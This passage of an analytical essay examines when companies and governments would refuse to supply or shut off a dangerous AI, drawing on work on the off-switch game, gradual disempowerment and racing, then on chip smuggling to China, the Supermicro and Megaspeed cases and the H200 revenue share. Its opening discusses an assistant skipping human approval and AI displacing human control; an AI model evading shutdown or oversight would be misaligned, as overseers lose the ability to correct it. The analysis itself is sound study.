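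Deference can fail even when the human and the AI want the same thing, if they know different things. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows the version of the computer's operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. Code for the older version at worst fails harmlessly, but code for the newer version can crash the computer. If the assistant always asks before running the code, their average payoff is 1. If it asks only when the code is for the newer version, and otherwise runs it without asking, their average payoff is 1.75.

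Garber and colleagues also find cases in which giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less. A cloud provider that learns more about a customer's AI may therefore get better at deciding when to stop it without making the AI more willing to stop. As long as the provider controls the power supply, it doesn't need the AI's cooperation, and the main uncertainty is whether the provider wants to cut the power.

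### Institutions that live on AI income

Governments are the obvious bodies to penalise suppliers that profit from a dangerous AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments too may lose their reasons to restrain AI. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need people's labour and taxes, and need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. If AI does most of this work, states will depend on AI profits for revenue and on AI systems for security, and will have less need to keep their citizens prosperous or content.

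Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Such a state taxes its people little, and they take less part in politics. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This outcome can arise without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power, because each institution follows its own incentives. Companies that build AI have an incentive to oppose some regulation, and they can do so more effectively as they grow richer.

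In the denial condition, the government's g therefore rises as more of its revenue comes from AI, and its s falls because it loses less when its citizens suffer. Suppose that g grows from $2 billion to $20 billion and s falls from 25% to 5%, with H and r as before. At first the government gains from cutting off the AI if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1.6%, but afterwards it gains only if that chance is above 80%. If AI companies also persuade the government to weaken enforcement, q and F fall for everyone else.

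Norway is one exception to the comparison with oil. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the order of events matters. Some advocates of early action rely on a similar point. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could fund support for people who lose their jobs, but it would also make government revenue depend on how much AI runs, so a government would lose revenue by switching any of it off.

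Kulveit and colleagues regard taxes and limits on AI mainly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that holds back may lose power to others that don't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that states may stop serving most citizens but doubts that everyone will lose power. It argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own the capital, so the income will go to them. The United States, China and a few companies would make the main decisions, and their leaders would want to stay in control. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would get ample warning that they were losing it. The author thinks they could probably coordinate because there would be so few of them. The author guesses that all humans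 losing power, despite AI that does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

That is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it gives less reason to rely on denial. A small group that owned the AI would have a high s for threats to its own position and would probably cut off an AI that tried to displace it. The group would have a low s for harm to everyone else and would collect most of the income, so it would have less to gain by cutting off an AI that harmed only others. The objection also assumes that legal ownership will continue to bring real control, which it may not. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend them.

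Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect, as when depositors hear that a bank may fail and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could produce protest movements and political conflict well before the technology arrives. In the denial condition, that pressure would raise F and q, and a company that angered its customers would profit less from supplying.

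Jedlička uses his historical comparisons as illustrations and does not claim that resistance will be strong enough. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect it to weaken, since strikes are less effective when AI can do the work, as are protests when AI helps the police predict them. Public pressure is therefore likely to be most effective early, while governments still depend on workers and taxpayers.

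### What the condition leaves out

People have motives other than gain. An executive may refuse out of conscience to keep an AI running, and engineers may threaten to resign. Others may keep it running because they want power or believe it will do great good. Becker put such influences into a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law. These motives could decide many close cases, such as that of the seller in a shortage whose two options differ by only $0.05 billion.

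The condition also treats p as known, but a controller has to estimate it. A controller with $2 billion at stake has a motive to believe the risk is small. It can find respectable support for that belief because, as Jedlička notes, leading AI researchers range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. In the shortage example, a seller that puts the yearly risk at 0.7% instead of 1% will supply the AI. If ten suppliers make honest but different estimates, the AI will get its compute from one of the most optimistic.

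If everyone died, the controller's owners would lose everything they have, and selfish owners would put a large but finite value on avoiding that. Suppose they would pay up to $500 billion, so that s × H is $500 billion. With p at 1% and r at one half, refusing is worth $2.5 billion a year to them, more than the $2 billion they would give up. Selfish owners could therefore have more reason to refuse when their own lives are at risk than when the risk is a $1 trillion disaster that falls mostly on other people.

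That reasoning fails if they believe that a rival will go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals in a race to deploy an AI that could ruin them both. Each suffers the same catastrophe whichever of them deploys it, so the harm cancels out of each rival's decision to wait or go ahead. In the denial condition this corresponds to r = 1, where the size of H no longer matters. Tan finds that a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which both race at an expected loss. The result depends on his assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival will not stop. If there is a real chance that the rival will stop, concern for survival matters again.

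Tan proposes to change the rivals' incentives with liability of about twice the cost of the catastrophe to each of them. He concedes that no court could collect it after an extinction but thinks the prospect of liability would still deter a company, because the same failure might cause a smaller disaster that the company survives. Shavell's limit applies here too, since a company would treat a liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets. Tan's other proposal, that the winner share the prize with the loser, avoids this problem because it reduces the gain from going first without anyone having to collect damages afterwards.

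## Do chip sellers refuse buyers they profit from?

US export controls on AI chips are the largest test so far of whether companies turn away buyers they could profit from. The controls rely on Nvidia, the server makers and the resellers, who have to find out where an order is going and refuse it if the chips would end up in China without a licence. Diversion means moving lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them. The number of chips diverted to China is a rough measure of how often nobody in the supply chain refused.

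### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

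Smuggled chips have to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach users in China, so researchers can count them at either point, and Epoch AI counted them at both.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled to China, Epoch AI added up the public allegations from indictments and journalists in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have arrived, and raised it for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Its best guess is that the public evidence covers 25% of diverted compute, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Roughly, if half of the alleged compute reached China and made up a quarter of all smuggled compute, the total would be about 560,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain number,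 and got a median of 530,000.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips arrived by multiplying the number of dealers in China by what each sells. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers that year, that a typical dealer sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that dealers handled about 82% of smuggled chips. This gave a median estimate of 700,000. The final estimate combines the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion evidence.

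The two largest cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the H100-equivalents allegedly diverted. One participant in the Supermicro case has pleaded guilty, while prosecutors had announced no charges in the Megaspeed case by mid-November 2026. If the Megaspeed allegation is false, the diversion estimate falls considerably. The resale estimate is a partial check because it doesn't depend on either case. But it depends on how much a typical dealer sells, and the high end of the range for that figure is almost sixty times the low end.

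Two earlier estimates are lower, though all three ranges overlap. Grunewald and Fist made the first for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and Zakaria made the second for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled through 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | None | None |
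| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in chips because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were recent and powerful. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

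Public records confirm that restricted chips reach Chinese users but give little indication of the scale. C4ADS (2026), which researches trade and company data, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. One buyer in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* is a state-owned institute that ordered four A100s, which the United States has restricted since October 2022. The 56 chips are about one in 8,000 of those in Epoch AI's estimate, but C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

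The delay formula gives a rough idea of how much time smuggling has saved Chinese developers. If a third of their compute was smuggled, perfect enforcement would have left them with two-thirds of what they had. They would have reached a given level of capability about four months later if the compute needed for it falls threefold a year, or about two months later if it falls tenfold. At the top of Epoch AI's range, where more than half of China's compute was smuggled, the delays would have been at least about eight and four months. This assumes that the developers could not have replaced the missing chips, for example by renting more compute abroad.

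### The Supermicro case

Supermicro is a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send such servers to China. The prosecutors do not name the manufacturer, but news reports identify it as Supermicro. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI reads the indictment as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth ended up there.

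Two of the three accused worked for the manufacturer. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and director who headed its business development, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside broker. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in charge of the case, said the purpose of the deception was "to drive sales and generate revenues". The manufacturer would have gained from those sales even if its other managers did not know about the deception.

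The manufacturer's compliance team was supposed to stop the sales, with Commerce Department inspectors as a second check. Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived both about who would use the servers. If so, control over the sales was divided within the company. Its sales staff had a reason to approve the orders, its compliance staff had a duty to refuse them, and the sales side controlled much of the information that compliance relied on. Epoch AI notes that the indictment, which made the case public, came long after BIS put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company.

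AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw did or what anyone else at the company knew. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, has said that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and it ended its relationship with all three men.

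Even so, the company's shares fell from $30.79 to $22.56 within about a week, after these charges and another smuggling case that involved its servers, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Shareholders also sued. For a listed company, such losses add to the penalty F even if no authority fines it.

A case in Taiwan raises a similar problem inside Nvidia. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro. Nvidia's sales of high-end servers require a strict review, and staff must visit any customer that buys more than eight. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. They say 74 servers reached China and another 56 never left Taiwan. Nvidia said it would work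 with the authorities, while Supermicro said its own cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees. If the charge against the Nvidia manager is true, the safeguard failed because the person whose approval it depended on let the chips through.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia's staff visited its sites and catalogued hardware equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Some of the other 50,000 allegedly went to China. Epoch AI includes all 50,000 in its list of allegations, but the range it uses for this case in its simulation starts at zero.

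Nvidia earned money from Megaspeed's purchases, inspected Megaspeed's stock, and reported its findings to US officials. In December 2025 it said that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia reported visiting said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not a relative of his.

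According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation.

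An Nvidia spokesperson stressed to the Financial Times that the company had blocked Megaspeed voluntarily (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. Nor had it sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, its formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

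Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed fits the denial condition, and it probably cost Nvidia little. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports, spread over more than two years, equal about 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and other buyers were waiting for the same chips. An unlawful sale was also much more likely to come to light once investigators had asked for the sales records. But nobody has established that Nvidia stopped selling for these reasons. One person familiar with the call told Bloomberg that Nvidia's general counsel had given a White House official a different reason, the bad publicity around Alice Huang. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Jensen Huang did not know or could not recall why Nvidia had stopped selling.

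Huang had long denied that Nvidia's most advanced chips were reaching China unlawfully. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company still said claims about Megaspeed had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". In a prepared statement to two House committees on 1 December, Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. According to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang had agreed by the end of an 11-hour interview that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't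 know".

Two days later he repeated the admission in public, telling the Senate Banking Committee that, to his regret, he now believed smugglers were moving computers that contain Nvidia's chips (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said he had learned in 2024 of the government's investigation of Megaspeed, and that Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. He also said Nvidia cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of boosting profits for years at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

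Huang admitted that smuggling happens, but not that Megaspeed did it or that Nvidia broke the law. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months without finding evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it repeated its denial and said that Alice Huang had had no role there since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). No court has ruled on the allegation.

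Huang's testimony shows how little a seller may know about a customer worth billions of dollars. Under the denial condition, a seller that never learns where its chips go can honestly estimate that the chance of harm is near zero and keep selling. It also has a better defence if investigators arrive. A seller will check more carefully only if ignorance puts it at a disadvantage, as it would under a law that made it liable for failing to check.

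### What a reseller stands to gain

A reseller who sends chips to China bears almost none of the harm that Chinese AI might do. In the denial condition s is then close to zero, and all that remains is

q × F > g

where q is the chance of a penalty, F its size and g the gain the reseller gives up by refusing.

Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a reseller buys $10 million of servers and could sell them lawfully for about the same amount. By refusing a Chinese buyer, the reseller gives up $5 million to $10 million. If the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty has to exceed $20 million ($5 million/0.25) at the lower mark-up, or $40 million ($10 million/0.25) at the higher one, to outweigh that gain on average, which is two to four times what the reseller paid for the servers.

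The 25% is Epoch AI's guess at the share of diverted compute that has become known. This differs from a seller's chance of punishment, q, because some cases have been reported only in newspapers. If authorities penalise half of the known cases, q is 12.5%. The table shows how much the results depend on q.

| Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed if chips sell for 1.5 times the original price | Penalty needed if they sell for twice the original price |
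|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 times the goods' value | 10 times |
| 12.5% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 50% | The goods' value | 2 times |
| 80% | 0.6 times | 1.25 times |

The mark-up somewhat overstates the gain, because it also has to cover transport and payments to everyone else involved. Seizure also lowers the fine needed. If the authorities always seized a caught reseller's goods before the buyer paid, the reseller would lose V as well, and a fine of between 0.5 and 2 times V would be enough at a 25% chance of being caught. But Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender can reveal shipments that arrived long ago.

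For a manufacturer, by contrast, the loss from refusing an order depends on whether someone else would buy the chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about three-quarters, so refusing an order worth V would cost it 0.75V if nobody else wanted the chips, and the penalty for selling would have to exceed 3V to deter the sale. In a shortage, when Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else for 5% less, refusing costs 0.05V and a penalty of 0.2V is enough.

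A shortage doesn't give smugglers the same reason to refuse buyers in China, because no lawful buyer matches the price there. Export controls create much of that price difference. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in the next three months. When the government relaxed the rule in July, demand on the grey market seemed to fall. Stricter controls therefore encourage smuggling, even though they give lawful sellers more reason to refuse.

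### Fines, prison and the chance of getting caught

Under US law, the largest administrative fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. Twice the value only just reaches the bottom of the range needed to remove a reseller's incentive to smuggle. If the authorities value the transaction at the smuggler's resale price, the maximum rises to three to four times the original price. That is enough to deter a reseller at the lower mark-up, but at the higher one the reseller would exactly break even.

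The flat amount makes the law tougher on small shipments, because it exceeds four times the value of goods worth less than about $94,000. The shipments that C4ADS found averaged about $268,000, so if each counted as one violation, the limit for a typical shipment was twice its value.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has imposed the maximum penalty in at least one large case. Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, paid $252 million in February 2026 for sending about $126 million of equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List, BIS announced. Most settlements are for less than the maximum, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. Companies that promptly report their own violations can get a reduced penalty. This lowers F but may uncover cases that BIS would have missed.

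A Californian manufacturer that sold about $400,000 of brushes to two listed Chinese companies received a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the goods, but KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes the penalty as suspended. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* lists two more penalties, $95 million for Cadence Design Systems and $1.5 million for Exyte Management. None of the three was for selling AI chips. Peters, a BIS official, has argued that the maximum fines are too low, and the reseller calculation supports that view.

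Fines also fail against companies with few assets, as Shavell's analysis predicts. A front company that has already passed on billions of dollars of servers may own almost nothing by the time anyone fines it. A fine of twice the value of the servers in the Supermicro case would be $5 billion.

Offenders can be imprisoned regardless of what they own. Criminal export violations carry up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a broker expects to make $10 million and has a 25% chance of going to prison. The threat of prison deters him only if he would give up more than $40 million to avoid the sentence. Many people probably would if the sentence were 20 years, and far fewer if it were one. The threat also doesn't deter people whom US authorities can't arrest. Selling controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers there face little risk.

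In the largest completed prosecution described so far, which the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper, the Texan businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Authorities also seized more than $50 million in chips and cash and charged two other men, according to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. The company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, and even the maximum deters only an offender who has more than a 50% chance of paying it.

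Enforcement seems to be growing. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, and it says monetary penalties across all export cases are 18 times what they were under Biden. Federal agents arrested another reseller in October over more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. But six investigations are few compared with the 70 to 100 dealers journalists found in China in 2024. BIS also needs other governments' help to inspect warehouses abroad, as it did in Singapore. C4ADS recommends closer cooperation with Southeast Asian governments and checks on buyers after the sale. Chips that report their own location could make these checks easier.

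If better detection raised q from 25% to 50%, the current maximum penalty of twice the goods' value would be just enough even for chips that sell at double the price.

### What happened when sellers did refuse

In one case, sellers refused a large order and the buyers apparently never got the chips. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, placed in a Thai company's name. The buyers had already paid more than $20 million. The server maker, probably Supermicro according to CRN, noticed signs that the real customer was Chinese. The chip maker, probably Nvidia, then could not verify the Thai customer, and the sale collapsed. Three people face charges, which remain allegations.

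In April 2024 the same group allegedly tried to buy from the same server maker through a second Thai company, and failed again. One member had described the trade to potential partners as "millions of dollars in profits per order". Nvidia told CRN that the complaint shows its checks work well and that the would-be smugglers got no chips from it. The checks did work here, but supply was short and the sellers could probably find other customers. Prosecutors also describe other schemes in which Nvidia's and the server maker's products reached China, so one success is weak evidence of how often the checks work.

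Accounts differ on who alerted the authorities. CRN reports that BIS received an anonymous email with screenshots, while The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off investigators. The difference affects how far the government can rely on sellers to report suspicious orders. Such a report can protect every seller, because a buyer who is only refused is free to try the next one.

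Nvidia's refusal to supply Megaspeed seems to have achieved less. Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg examined show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments. Nvidia says that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but that would not obviously explain so many chips. Megaspeed may have bought from another supplier, received chips through one of Nvidia's hardware partners, or moved stock that it had bought earlier. In any of these cases, Nvidia's block did not by itself keep new chips from arriving. Megaspeed also remained an official Nvidia cloud partner.

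A private block list binds only the company that keeps it, while the Entity List binds every seller of goods under US export rules and so lowers r, the chance that a refused customer finds another supplier. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List in late November 2026. That was about 17 months after Nvidia's own refusal and about two years after the government opened its investigation. Nvidia says it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and the government said no. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has blamed Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, for not acting sooner.

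## Do governments keep refusing when they share the revenue?

The Commerce Department also decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. The US government gained little directly from allowing a sale until 2025, when it began to ask for a percentage of the sales.

### From a ban to a percentage

The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip when it began to require licences for it in April 2025. In August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 and AMD sell the MI308 in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

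On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. This time the government's share was 25%. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told Congress Trump had started at 50%, Huang himself had suggested 15%, and he had accepted when Trump decided on 25%.

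The rule putting this into practice followed on 13 January 2026. Officials now consider each H200 application individually, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The applicant must show that the exports won't reduce the chip production available to US customers and that the buyer has compliance procedures, including checks on its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

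The 25% became a tariff on imports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids charging for licence applications. But TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for their security test before they go to China, and the government charges the tariff when they arrive. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the H200 arrangement a workaround.

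### How much money and how many chips

The H20 deal raised very little, and possibly nothing. Nvidia reported about $60 million in sales under the August 2025 licences, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified on 2 December 2026 that he had told the administration the company would not pay, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) notes that his statement does not settle whether Nvidia eventually paid. According to BigGo Finance, Huang also said that Nvidia had never paid the government a fee or revenue share before the 25% arrangement.

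Sales of the H200 started slowly. Nvidia received a licence for small amounts in February 2026 but reported no revenue from it at that point. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Nvidia reported that H200 sales to China were less than 1% of its data centre revenue for the quarter, and the company wrote off $400 million of excess stock.

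AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in the next quarter, the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, did not say why or for how long.

A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, roughly what the federal government collects in an hour. The actual payment may differ because customs officers may value a chip below its final price. Neither side has published the amount. So the government has probably received some money for H200s, but little compared with its total revenue.

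The number of chips also has to be estimated. The Chinese institutes in C4ADS's records paid about $30,000 for each restricted chip, and lawful buyers probably pay less. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 120,000 chips. Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. Nvidia can't have counted all of these as sold, because $2.4 billion would then be only about $4,000 per chip. Either most were still unsold or the 600,000 figure is too high.

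The licences allowed far more than this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000, including nearly 580,000 H200s. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the H200 licences alone covered almost as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

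If all 580,000 had reached Chinese developers, they would have added almost 30% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. By the delay formula, the developers would reach a given capability about three months sooner if compute needs fall threefold a year, or a little over one month sooner if they fall tenfold. The chips Nvidia actually sold save them two to three weeks at the slower rate. These figures are averages over all Chinese compute, and a leading laboratory that received a large share of the chips would gain more time.

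### Beijing refuses the chips

The Chinese government accounts for most of the gap between chips licensed and chips sold. In January 2026 it allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to order about 400,000 H200s, with conditions. A source told Reuters that the conditions were too restrictive and that customers were not yet placing orders, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. The United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but for a time no chips shipped.

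The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under import licences that Chinese officials grant case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company has to keep most of its US allowance outside the mainland. Companies can still use those chips remotely, although the US rule of November 2026 makes this harder. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

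The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports that Lutnick says Beijing blocks the purchases to protect China's own chip industry and avoid depending on the United States. Independent analysts at MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, give a similar explanation. They note that Chinese chips are not yet plentiful or powerful enough for the companies that build the largest models. Those companies got permission to buy American chips, while smaller ones with less urgent needs are being drawn towards domestic suppliers.

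Beijing is thus withholding compute from its own AI companies so that a foreign government will have less power over its supply later. It accepts slower progress now, but it isn't trying to restrain their AI. In the denial condition, the gain it forgoes is the one to three months that the chips would save its developers, and it seems to value a secure supply more. This is evidence that a state can turn down compute its own industry wants when it sees a large strategic benefit to itself.

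The US government had already approved several times as many H200s for China as ended up there, so the small number in China is not evidence that it kept refusing.

### Did security get a price?

Critics of the revenue share say a licence should depend on what the buyer could do with the chips, and that a payment to the US Treasury does not change this. After the H20 deal, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." After Huang's testimony, Meeks accused the administration of putting national security up for sale.

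Several facts support them. Trump and Huang settled the percentage by haggling, and nothing in Huang's account suggests that they based it on an estimate of the danger. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) says that the approvals covered Alibaba, Tencent and other companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms.

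A share of the revenue can change the government's incentives. Suppose Chinese companies would buy $10 billion of Nvidia's chips a year, and chips are so scarce that other customers would pay the same price. Without a share, refusing the licences costs the Treasury nothing, because Nvidia sells the chips elsewhere and pays the same tax on its profit. With a 25% tariff, the Treasury gives up $2.5 billion in tariff revenue by refusing. It gets about $0.5 billion of that back, because Nvidia has more taxable profit without the tariff and the federal rate is 21%. Refusing therefore costs the Treasury about $2 billion a year.

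Nobody fines a government for issuing a licence, so q × F is zero and only the harm can outweigh this gain. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example of a country that would suffer a quarter of the harm.

| Government's share of sales | Forgone gain per year | Yearly chance of disaster above which it gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Any |
| 15% | $1.2 billion | 0.9% |
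| 25% | $2.0 billion | 1.6% |
| 50% | $4.0 billion | 3.2% |

A share therefore matters most during a shortage, when refusing would otherwise cost the government nothing. If the Chinese market were worth $100 billion a year, as Huang told Congress, the gain from a 25% share would be about $20 billion and the threshold would be about 16%. That is an extreme case, because other customers could hardly buy that many chips, and such large sales would themselves make a disaster more likely.

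A tariff also makes sales to China less attractive to Nvidia, which pays nothing extra when it sells to anyone else. Huang said a 50% tariff would make it very hard to profit. Economists recommend charges on harmful activities because a seller who must pay for the harm to other people takes that harm into account. A government that used the tariff this way would first have to estimate the harm, and it would have to refuse any sale too dangerous for a charge to cover.

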